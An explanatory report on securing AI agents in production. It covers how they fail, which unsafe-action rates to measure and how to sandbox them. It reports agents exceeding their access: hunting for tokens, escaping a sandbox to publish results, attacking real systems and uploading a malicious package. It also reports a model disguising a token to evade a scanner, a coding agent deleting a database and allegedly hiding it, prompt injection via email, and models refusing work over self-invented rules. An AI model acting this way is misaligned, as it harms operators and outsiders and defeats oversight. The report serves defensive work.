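# Monitoring and constraining AI agents in production: unsafe actions, leaked secrets and privilege escalation

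## How an agent acts on real systems, and how its actions go wrong

An AI agent consists of a language model and surrounding software that together pursue a task by calling tools in a loop. An agent runs commands, edits files, sends web requests and logs in to services, sometimes for hours with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. Companies already leave real work to agents. In the announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and research agents that run overnight at Nuro, a self-driving company.

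An agent can do harm by deleting data that has no backup, by publishing a secret (a password, key or token that grants access to whoever holds it), or by gaining or using access beyond what its task was meant to have, which security engineers call privilege escalation. Most of the defences, such as permissions, isolation, logs and backups, come from ordinary computer security. But agents differ from ordinary programs because a model picks each command as it goes. The operator cannot list those choices in advance, and text that the model reads along the way can change them.

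### The path of one action

The running example is an invented company with a maintenance agent. The agent fixes bugs in the company's repository, which stores its source code and the history of every change. For that work it has access to a test database and an issue tracker, where staff and customers report bugs. It also has a cloud role, a named set of permissions in the company's account with a cloud provider. The same account holds production, the live systems that customers depend on. The agent takes one million actions a month. An action is one tool call that has an effect or accesses something, such as a shell command, a file write or a web request. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions occurs ten times a month on average.

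Suppose a customer reports that the order page crashes. The harness, the software that connects the model to the computer, sends the model the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the bug report, a description of each tool and the results of earlier calls, all as text. The model replies with text that includes a tool's name and arguments, such as a shell command that resets a table in the test database. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The harness applies any rules the operator has set and starts the command, which connects to the database and presents a credential. If the credential is valid and covers the operation, the database resets the table. The harness returns the output to the model as text, and the model proposes its next call. The whole run, from the first instruction to the last action, is called a session.

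The database checks only the credential, not whether the command serves the bug fix. If the agent's cloud role has rights over production, a command that names a production server by mistake will succeed there just as it would have on the test server.

### Three points of control

An operator can intervene before the session, when the agent proposes an action, or after the action runs. Before the session, the operator decides which files and network addresses the agent's sandbox leaves open and which credentials the agent holds. When the model proposes a call, a fixed rule, a person or an automatic reviewer (a separate model call) can approve or refuse it before the harness runs it. Afterwards, logs and a session monitor, which reads the sequence of actions, can reveal harm, and the operator can revoke credentials and restore what the agent destroyed.

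Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance on controls for several stages of an agent's work. Its lead authors, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend tying every data query to the permissions of the person the agent acts for, so that the agent cannot fetch a record that person could not open. A policy engine would check each tool call and refuse any that no rule allows. Backups would be stored where the agent's credentials cannot reach them, and an unalterable log would record every prompt, call and response. The article cites no trial of this expert advice.

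Each point has a gap that the others have to cover. The maintenance agent needs write access to the repository, so limiting its access will not stop it from writing a bad change there. A check on single actions can pass a series of steps that are harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such series, in which a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model, which then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Detection after the fact still lets a company replace a leaked key, but it comes too late for irreversible harm such as a leaked customer list.

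Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its cybersecurity evaluations had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced an automatic reviewer for Claude Code in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By default, Claude Code had asked the user to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, starting with four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

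An overeager agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error during a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like competent problem-solving. A human engineer might well have done the same, though a careful one would have asked first.

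An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what an action will affect. For example, it might mistake a shared resource for a test resource, or another person's code branch for its own. In one case from the same log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else.

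In a prompt injection attack, an attacker tries to redirect the agent by placing text where the agent will read it. This can work because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every file or web page it opens as text in one context, and it cannot reliably tell an instruction from a passage that only looks like one. *Agentic Security*, a slide presentation (Sotiropoulos, 2026), uses as its worked example a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction. When the victim later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant instead sends the conversation and earlier attachments out of the company. The victim doesn't click on anything, and the assistant acts with the victim's own permissions.

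Rittenhouse and Johnson find that the risk is greatest when a single agent has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information outside. The maintenance agent works with company code and with bug reports that any customer can write, so it meets all three conditions if outsiders can read its replies in the issue tracker.

The last cause is a misaligned model, which Anthropic defines as one that pursues a goal of its own. In a hypothetical case, a maintenance agent switches off the logging of its actions to protect a goal nobody gave it. The cause makes little difference to how an operator should respond in the moment, because the defence in all four cases is to block the call. It matters afterwards, when the operator tries to prevent a repeat. A clearer request might have kept the agent from trying to delete the wrong job, but an attacker whose hidden instruction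 fails can write another.

### What Anthropic had seen by March 2026, and what came later

By March, Anthropic had examples of overeager behaviour and honest mistakes from its internal testing and had tuned the reviewer to both. It attributed three past incidents to overeagerness. One agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. The examples from its log included no prompt injection, and it wrote of misaligned models, "We don't currently see this in practice."

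On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and in September it disclosed a fourth. The models were solving capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

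In July, Anthropic judged that the models in these incidents had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation, which would make the attacks honest mistakes. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. Investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing the evidence. Clearer signs of a real network did little to change its actions, and the model stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The investigators now describe the incidents as misaligned and fault the models for biased reasoning, which favours whatever justifies carrying on, and for recklessness in pursuit of the task. They also report no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

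By the March definition, Anthropic has still not reported a model with a goal of its own. It has reported something closer to overeager behaviour, more severe than anyone at the company had expected, which it now also calls misalignment. The finding carries over to businesses only to a limited extent, because these models had orders to attack something and ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it is judging its own product. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has an agreement to investigate.

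Milder cases also occur outside attack exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the summer's incidents.

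In November, several users claimed that Claude was deliberately sabotaging their projects, including AI research. Anthropic denied it. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that company spokesman Edwin Arbus blamed excessive caution, saying that in long sessions the model sometimes follows rules it has made up so strictly that it refuses actions available to it. Some of the users' evidence came from the model's own admissions. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* quotes an objection from Drew Breunig, a company founder, that a model will nearly always apologise after a failed session, even when its decision was right. In September, Anthropic had similarly regretted inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. An operator who wants to know why an agent did something should start with the record of its actions and treat its explanation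 as one more piece of evidence.

### Why a system prompt does not enforce a limit

Operators often write limits into the system prompt, such as "do not touch production" or "do not send data outside the company." A good instruction makes the model less likely to produce a forbidden tool call, but it does not change the agent's access to files, network routes or credentials. If the model produces the call anyway, the harness runs it unless someone has built a check to block it.

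In one example from OpenAI's account, staff had told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. Its sandbox should have blocked the upload, but after an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and published the results. Earlier models had given up at that step. Both the staff's instruction and the sandbox failed, so the case is also evidence against relying on one sandbox alone.

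Competing text is only one reason an agent may stop following an instruction. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and attackers can use prompt injection to override instructions directly. Rittenhouse and Johnson conclude that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring vendor Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* for putting a checkpoint between the agent and its tools and not giving the agent unrestricted credentials. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the OpenAI case independently supports it.

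Careful prompts still help. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The company now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because a false claim may have led the models to question whether the systems they saw were real. The same guidance requires partners to isolate the models, verify the isolation before every evaluation, and use a monitor that can end the run.

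### The matching OWASP categories

Security teams often classify incidents using lists from OWASP, an open community of security specialists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10. Five apply most directly to the maintenance agent.

| OWASP entry | OWASP's description or example | In the invented maintenance agent |
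|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts turn assistants into channels for data theft (EchoLeak) | A bug report hides an instruction to post a configuration file publicly |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Agents bend legitimate tools to destructive ends (Amazon Q) | The ordinary database tool empties a table that others need |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope | The cloud role changes production during a test fix |
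| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Natural-language input leads to remote code execution (AutoGPT) | The agent runs a script to which a bug report links |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Misalignment, concealment and self-directed action (Replit) | The agent switches off its own logging |

The remaining entries cover the supply chain of tools and components (ASI04), poisoned memory (ASI06), insecure messages between agents (ASI07), failures that cascade through automated pipelines (ASI08) and people who approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation sounds convincing (ASI09). OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list. It reflects which risks they consider important, not how often each one occurs.

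OWASP's categories match only some of Anthropic's causes. Prompt injection corresponds to ASI01 and a misaligned model to ASI10, but overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the two causes Anthropic had seen by March, have no entry of their own. They fall under ASI02 or ASI03, where Sotiropoulos's worked examples both involve an attacker.

In the Replit case, according to Sotiropoulos, a coding agent invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database, and Replit's chief executive said that it then hid the deletion and lied about it. The deletion alone could be classed as an overeager action or a mistake, but the alleged concealment makes "rogue" a plausible label. A team that logs its incidents by OWASP code therefore needs a second field for the cause. Otherwise, it will put an agent that misread a server name in the same category as one that hid what it had done.

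## Which rates of unsafe action to measure

An incident log yields only counts, even if it records a category and a cause for every entry. To find out whether an agent has become safer since last month, or is safer than another agent, the operator has to turn each count into a rate by dividing it by the number of times the event could have happened.

Public collections of incidents don't give a rate of unsafe actions. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for Cyera, which sells data security. They used a Claude model and then a manual review to narrow the records to 344 cases in which an agent harmed a business, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Nobody knows how many agents were running in that period or how many actions they took, so the 188 cases could represent a tiny risk per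 action or a serious one.

The trend is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If cases grew fivefold while use grew tenfold, the risk per action would have halved. The count is also incomplete. The researchers expect companies to keep quiet about leaked secrets and unauthorised permission changes, so their 22 cases of exposed data are weak evidence of how common such leaks are. The cases in their three categories add up to 218, which matches neither headline figure.

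Collections like this are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. Sixty-five of Cyera's cases involved deleted data or code, which is a good reason to test backups. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents and attributes most real-world harm to agents' own decisions, whereas prompt injection appears mostly in researchers' demonstrations. Coding agents account for 67 of these incidents and browser agents for 17, but coding agents may do far more work, so the counts alone don't show how much more dangerous they are.

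### Deciding what counts as dangerous

Whether a command is unsafe depends on more than its text. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team that ran coding agents with approvals switched off, on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two agents issued DROP TABLE commands, which delete a database table, against production systems. In both cases the developer had recently created the table as scratch space and planned to rebuild it, so the deletion was authorised and did no harm. A monitor that treats every DROP TABLE as dangerous would have logged both deletions as incidents. But a team that counts only losses might have missed that the same setup could later destroy a table that was still needed.

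An operator can handle such cases by labelling each action for the harm it could do and for whether the user authorised it. An action counts as dangerous if the possible harm is above a set level and the user did not authorise it. The excessive access on those machines belongs in a separate list of faults to fix, since no dangerous action took place.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can overstep. A run counts as "wrong target" if the agent acted on something the user did not mean, as when the maintenance agent empties a production table instead of the test table. It counts as "overscope" if the action was broader or more destructive than the task required, even on the right target, as when the agent deletes the whole test database to reset one table. The test suite scores both separately from whether the agent finished, because an agent can complete its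 task through destructive actions. The suite's designers write down the intended action in advance, but in production somebody has to reconstruct it from the user's request.

### Six rates and the decisions that depend on them

The attempt rate is the share of the agent's proposed actions that are dangerous. It measures the agent's behavior before any check intervenes, so it is the figure to watch when the operator changes the model, the instructions or the kind of task.

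Two further rates describe the check. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through, and it determines whether the check can be the only safeguard between the agent and production. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks. It determines how much work the check disrupts, and so whether people leave it switched on. Making a check stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate.

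The harmful-session rate is the share of sessions with at least one completed harmful action. People delegate whole tasks rather than single actions, so this rate helps them decide which tasks to give an agent. Operators can't reliably calculate it from the attempt rate. If one action in 10,000 were a dangerous attempt and these attempts occurred at random, a session of 200 actions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one. But attempts tend to cluster, because an agent that is refused one route may try another, so a hundred attempts could come from a hundred sessions or from ten.

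Completed harm by severity is the number of harmful actions that took effect per 100,000 actions, calculated separately for each severity level. This rate is the main basis for deciding whether to continue, restrict or end a deployment.

Time to detection is the time between a harmful action taking effect and a person or monitor recognising it. It shows which harms a response can still limit. Halamish and Tokarev describe an agent that deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software supplier to car-rental firms, in nine seconds. No person could have responded in time, so only tighter access or backups out of the agent's reach could have helped. The 23 cases of silent damage, such as invented records or faked test results, are at the other extreme. An average over detected incidents leaves out undiscovered ones, so it can be misleadingly short when monitoring is poor. The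 median and the slowest tenth are more informative, especially alongside the number of incidents that customers or outsiders noticed first.

The choice of denominator can change a rate a great deal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot of 10,000 actions to illustrate the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The refusal rate is about 1% of reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI publishes both versions as approval rates, 99.1% and 99.93%. A company that compared its own rate for reviewed actions with another company's rate for all actions would conclude that it had a problem, even though the two systems might behave identically. Neither rate measures safety, because neither shows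 whether the refused actions were dangerous or the approved ones harmless.

### Working the numbers for one month

The expected number of dangerous actions that get through is a product of three terms:

**completed dangerous actions = actions × attempt rate × miss rate**

If one in 10,000 of the maintenance agent's million monthly actions is a dangerous attempt, a round number chosen for illustration, the agent makes 100 such attempts a month. In March 2026, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's automatic reviewer. A reviewer with that miss rate would stop 83 of the 100 attempts and let 17 through.

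The reviewer also examines 999,900 harmless actions and blocks 0.4% of them, or about 4,000. Altogether it blocks roughly 4,083 actions, and only 83 of those blocks, about 2%, stop something dangerous. The share is low because dangerous actions are so rare to begin with. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. With *a* for the attempt rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that stop a real danger is

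**a(1 − m) ÷ [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f]**

The next table keeps the reviewer the same and changes only the assumed attempt rate.

| Assumed attempt rate | Dangerous attempts per month | Completed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that stop a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 170 | about 4,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.7 | about 4,000 | 0.2% |
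| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.17 | about 4,000 | 0.02% |

The number of false alarms barely changes between rows, because nearly all actions are harmless in every row. Completed harm is proportional to the attempt rate, so an operator who knows the attempt rate only to within a factor of ten can't estimate the expected harm any more precisely, however carefully the reviewer has been tested. The reviewer can still be useful when only a small share of its blocks stop dangerous actions. In the second row, it reduces the number of completed dangerous actions from 100 to 17.

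Whether 4,000 false alarms a month are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. In Claude Code, a refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way, so most refusals lead to just one retry. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If the same proportion held for the maintenance agent, its users would get about 1,700 unnecessary questions a month.

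The calculation also shows why a count of blocks is weak evidence that a check works. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May had included a refusal by the reviewer, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal even if every action is harmless. Somebody has to read a sample of the refusals to find out whether they blocked unsafe actions or were false alarms.

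#### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula uses a single miss rate, but the rate varies with the type of danger. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions by Anthropic's agents, while the same reviewer missed only 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out. An operator who expects both types should apply the formula to each separately and add the results.

It also assumes that the agent gives up after one refusal. If the agent tried three variants of a dangerous action, and the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that catches the first variant is likely to catch similar ones. Still, the miss rate per action can understate the risk per session.

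The third weakness concerns which actions the check examines. Claude Code lets file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. If only 300,000 of the maintenance agent's actions reached the reviewer, including all the dangerous ones, the same rates would give about 1,200 false alarms, and 6% of blocks would stop a dangerous action. The operator should count the actions that reach the reviewer and apply its error rates only to those.

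#### Estimating the attempt rate

An operator can estimate the attempt rate from the blocked actions. People review the blocks, or a random sample of them, to determine how many were dangerous. Dividing that number by the share of dangerous actions the check catches gives the total number of attempts. In the example, 83 confirmed blocks divided by 0.83 gives 100 attempts. The estimate is accurate only if the share caught is accurate, and the operator has to measure that share in a separate test.

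Finding the misses directly is much harder. In the example, only 17 of the nearly 996,000 actions that the reviewer allowed are dangerous. A random sample of 10,000 allowed actions would have only about a 16% chance of containing even one. Sampling more heavily where harm is likely, such as among deletions, uses of production credentials and uploads to outside addresses, makes more sense. The operator then has to correct for the heavier sampling when calculating an overall rate.

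### Grading severity

The total number of completed unsafe actions needs breaking down by severity, because seventeen actions might be seventeen overwritten scratch files or seventeen deleted customer tables. In a study of production sessions, Anthropic scored severity from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Damage to production, such as deleting rows from a live database, scores 7. Irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code, scores 10.

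Other scales grade the risk before an action runs. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), a personal blog post, describes how OpenAI's reviewer rates actions as low, medium, high or critical risk. Low and medium actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical ones. An operator needs both kinds of grade but should not mix them in one statistic, because a critical action that was refused caused no harm, while an action rated low in advance may delete the only copy of something.

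Few of the things that go wrong in ordinary coding work cause serious harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, from 20,574 sessions in 1,639 code repositories. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent damaged a system in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a repository's history and deleting uncommitted work.

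Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, which is closer to a production rate of serious harm than any figure from a list of incidents. It is probably still an undercount, because the method finds a problem only if the developer complained in the conversation. It misses damage that developers noticed later or repaired without comment. The logs also come from people who chose to publish their sessions, and private company projects are under-represented.

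Severity was also hard to grade. Two human experts agreed on 71% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the model matched their final verdict on 64%. When a category contains only 11 cases, a few grading errors can change its size considerably. Graders should disagree less if the scale is tied to facts they can check, such as whether the company could restore the data, whether anything left its systems, and whether customers noticed.

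In the same study, the number of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share of those problems in which the agent broke an explicit instruction rose. That share can rise even if agents break instructions less often, provided other problems decline faster. To measure how often agents break instructions, an operator has to divide those episodes by messages or sessions, not by all problems.

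### Anthropic's study of flagged sessions

The comparison behind Anthropic's severity scale is the most direct published attempt to show that automatic review reduces harm in production. It covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session for severity and, on a second 0–10 scale, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second grade separates harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

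At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, where the automatic reviewer decides, the figure was 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These percentages cover only sessions that already looked suspicious, so they are not rates of harm across all sessions. If the maintenance agent's million actions came from 5,000 sessions, applying 6.3% to those sessions would predict 315 serious incidents a month, a prediction the study does not support.

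Flagging could also distort the comparison between the modes. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, Anthropic's percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse overall. If the pipeline flagged equal numbers in both modes, auto mode's advantage would be real and large. Anthropic published neither the number of flagged sessions nor the share flagged in each mode, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. The shares could plausibly differ. If the pipeline flags sessions because the agent attempted something dangerous, auto mode will add flagged sessions in which the reviewer stopped the attempt and no harm followed.

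Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Those who work on production systems may prefer to approve each command themselves, and their mistakes would cause more severe harm under any form of review, which would make manual approval look worse. People who choose manual approval may also be more careful, which would make it look better. The grading model's errors would matter less if they affected both groups equally, but the model may grade transcripts that contain refusals differently from those that don't, and Anthropic reports no check of the grades against human judgement.

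The result is still consistent with a reviewer that prevents serious harm, and a gap of more than two to one is large. To establish the reviewer's effect, Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar sessions to the two modes, or at least grade a random sample of all sessions in each mode.

### Other production figures from 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids the problem of flagged samples by using 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. By Claude's classification, 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, which helps explain why so many of the catalogued incidents involve coding agents.

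The 0.8% figure covers all irreversible actions, including harmless ones. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most such emails are what the user wanted. At that rate, the maintenance agent would take 8,000 irreversible actions a month, compared with the 100 dangerous attempts assumed earlier. The figure is still useful for planning. Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action would produce about 270 requests a day, probably too many for one person to read carefully.

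The 73% is probably too high, because Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. The share also falls as tasks get harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic could not always distinguish real work from tests, because it could examine only single calls, not whole sessions. It believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations.

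OpenAI estimates some violation rates before it releases a model. In a method it calls deployment simulation, the new model rewrites the last reply in each of a sample of real past conversations, and an automatic grader counts the violations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. For the previous model, the simulated rates typically differed from those in real traffic by a factor of 1.2. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the figures count violations per turn of chat text, so they don't give a rate of unsafe actions.

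OpenAI has also simulated agents at work. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took more "severity-3" actions than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal coding traffic. These are actions a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low, but the calculation above requires a number, since even a low rate of one attempt in 10,000 leaves 17 completed dangerous actions a month. The trade publication Forkast also reports that GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer high-severity flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in internal simulations, but an operator cannot work out from this relative change how many remain.

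### The rates to report

A deployer should publish the raw numbers behind each rate, along with the period it covers, the model version and the definition of a dangerous action. Otherwise, readers can mistake a change in any of these for a change in safety.

| Rate | What to count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Dangerous actions proposed, including those a check stopped | All actions the agent proposed |
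| Harmful-session rate | Sessions with at least one completed harmful action | All sessions, flagged or not |
| Miss rate | Dangerous actions the check let through | All dangerous actions the check examined |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions the check blocked | All harmless actions the check examined |
| Completed harm by severity | Harmful actions that took effect, at each level | All actions the agent proposed, stated per 100,000 |
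| Time to detection | Time from effect to recognition, as a median and for the slowest tenth | All incidents discovered, including those outsiders found first |

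## Limiting files, commands and network access

An operator can reduce harm without improving the reviewer by making dangerous actions fail. If the maintenance agent has no network route to the production database, a command to empty a production table ends in a connection error, even if the reviewer misses it. The usual tool is a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network the agent can reach, regardless of the model's output.

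### Starting from what the task needs

The operator first lists what the task requires and denies everything else. The maintenance agent has to edit one copy of the repository, run its tests, connect to the test database, read and answer reports in the issue tracker, and download the libraries the code uses. It doesn't need production servers, other teams' repositories or the open web. A few supervised sessions will show what the list left out, such as a settings file that a tool keeps outside the project.

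Exceptions then need an order of precedence, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) proposes one. The guidance comes from the chipmaker's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. A company-wide list of forbidden files comes first, and no user can override it. Second, the agent may read and write freely in its workspace, the directory that holds the task's files, except for configuration files. Named exceptions, such as one particular key file, come third. Everything else stays blocked unless a person approves each case individually.

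### Confining writes and protecting configuration

Letting an agent write files outside its workspace is dangerous because computers run some files automatically. A shell, for example, executes its startup file whenever someone opens a terminal. An agent that can edit that file can add a command that will later run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

The workspace also contains such files, including hook configurations and often the agent's own settings and standing instructions. A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a certain event, such as saving a change to the repository's history. NVIDIA would block the agent from changing any of these files, even with the user's approval, so that people edit them only by hand. If an agent under an attacker's influence adds a malicious hook configuration to a shared repository, that configuration can affect everyone who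 copies the repository.

According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets the agent write to its workspace but keeps three directories read-only: `.codex`, `.agents` and `.git`, which holds the repository's history and hooks. Committing writes to `.git`, so under these defaults the maintenance agent could edit code freely but would need an approval, or a separate service, to commit it.

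Products differ more on reading. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not count this among its mandatory controls. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. This prevents many tools from breaking, but it can leave private keys readable. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that file and network limits depend on each other. A compromised agent could send out the keys it reads if network access is unrestricted, or alter the system to get network access if file access is unrestricted.

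### Why a permitted interpreter can run anything

Many operators try to limit an agent to a list of approved commands, called an allowlist. This works for a command with one narrow function, such as listing open change requests, but not for an interpreter, which executes whatever code it receives. For example, an agent that may write files and run Python can write and run any program.

Less obvious commands have the same effect. The test tool `pytest` runs the project's test files, and the maintenance agent's job includes writing tests. An operator who allows `pytest` but forbids the delete command has gained little, because a test can delete the same files. A package installer downloads other people's code and may run a script from the package during installation.

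NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) points out that an automatic reviewing model also tends to accept these commands, because ordinary development requires them constantly. The request looks like a routine test run unless the model also reads the test files. The harness can inspect a tool call before the command starts, but not the processes that the command then launches. The operating system can restrict the command and all of those processes, however they start.

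NVIDIA advises avoiding command-line tools wherever possible. But a maintenance agent that can't run tests would be of little use, so its operator should assume it can run any program and work out what such a program could reach. A strict command list still helps guard against accidents and gaps in the sandbox.

NVIDIA recommends installing packages only from validated repositories and blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses. A large public registry doesn't count as validated just because it is well known. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package stayed on PyPI for roughly an hour. The maintenance agent's operator could keep an internal mirror of approved packages. Codex's cloud version instead has a setup phase that can use the network to install what the project needs, after which the agent works offline by default.

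The sandbox also doesn't limit what the agent's code can do once it leaves the repository. That code will later run on the company's build servers, and perhaps in production, with whatever access those machines have. The machines need their own limits, and the code needs a review before it reaches them.

### Denying egress by default

Egress is network traffic leaving the environment where the agent runs. The operator blocks all of it except traffic to named destinations. This makes it harder to send data out and keeps an attacker from opening a direct connection to control the machine.

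A common way to enforce the list is to route every connection through a proxy, which checks each destination against the permitted ones. NVIDIA also recommends sending name lookups, which turn domain names into numeric addresses, only to trusted servers, because the lookups themselves can carry data out.

Small mistakes in network settings can give an agent much broader access than intended. In Codex, turning on network access without the proxy feature gives the agent unrestricted outbound access. A rule for `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, and a lone `*` allows any public host that no other rule denies. OpenAI describes the proxy's check of where a domain name resolves as best-effort, and advises adding controls at a lower network layer if an attacker might manipulate DNS lookups.

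Even a correct list of allowed domains gives only coarse control. If the maintenance agent can reach a public code-hosting site because the company's repository is there, it can also reach every other account on that site, including an attacker's. An allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped the OpenAI model that published its results there against instructions. An operator can limit this access with an internal copy of the repository or a gateway that checks which repository a request concerns.

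### Putting the limits out of the agent's reach

A limit is reliable only if the agent cannot change it. If the agent can edit the file that lists allowed domains, for example, it can remove the restriction. The operating system, a virtual machine or a firewall outside the agent's environment can enforce the limits instead, as long as the agent's account has no permission to change their settings.

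Sandboxing options differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. Some share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, memory and the network. A flaw in a shared kernel can give code inside the sandbox control of the whole machine.

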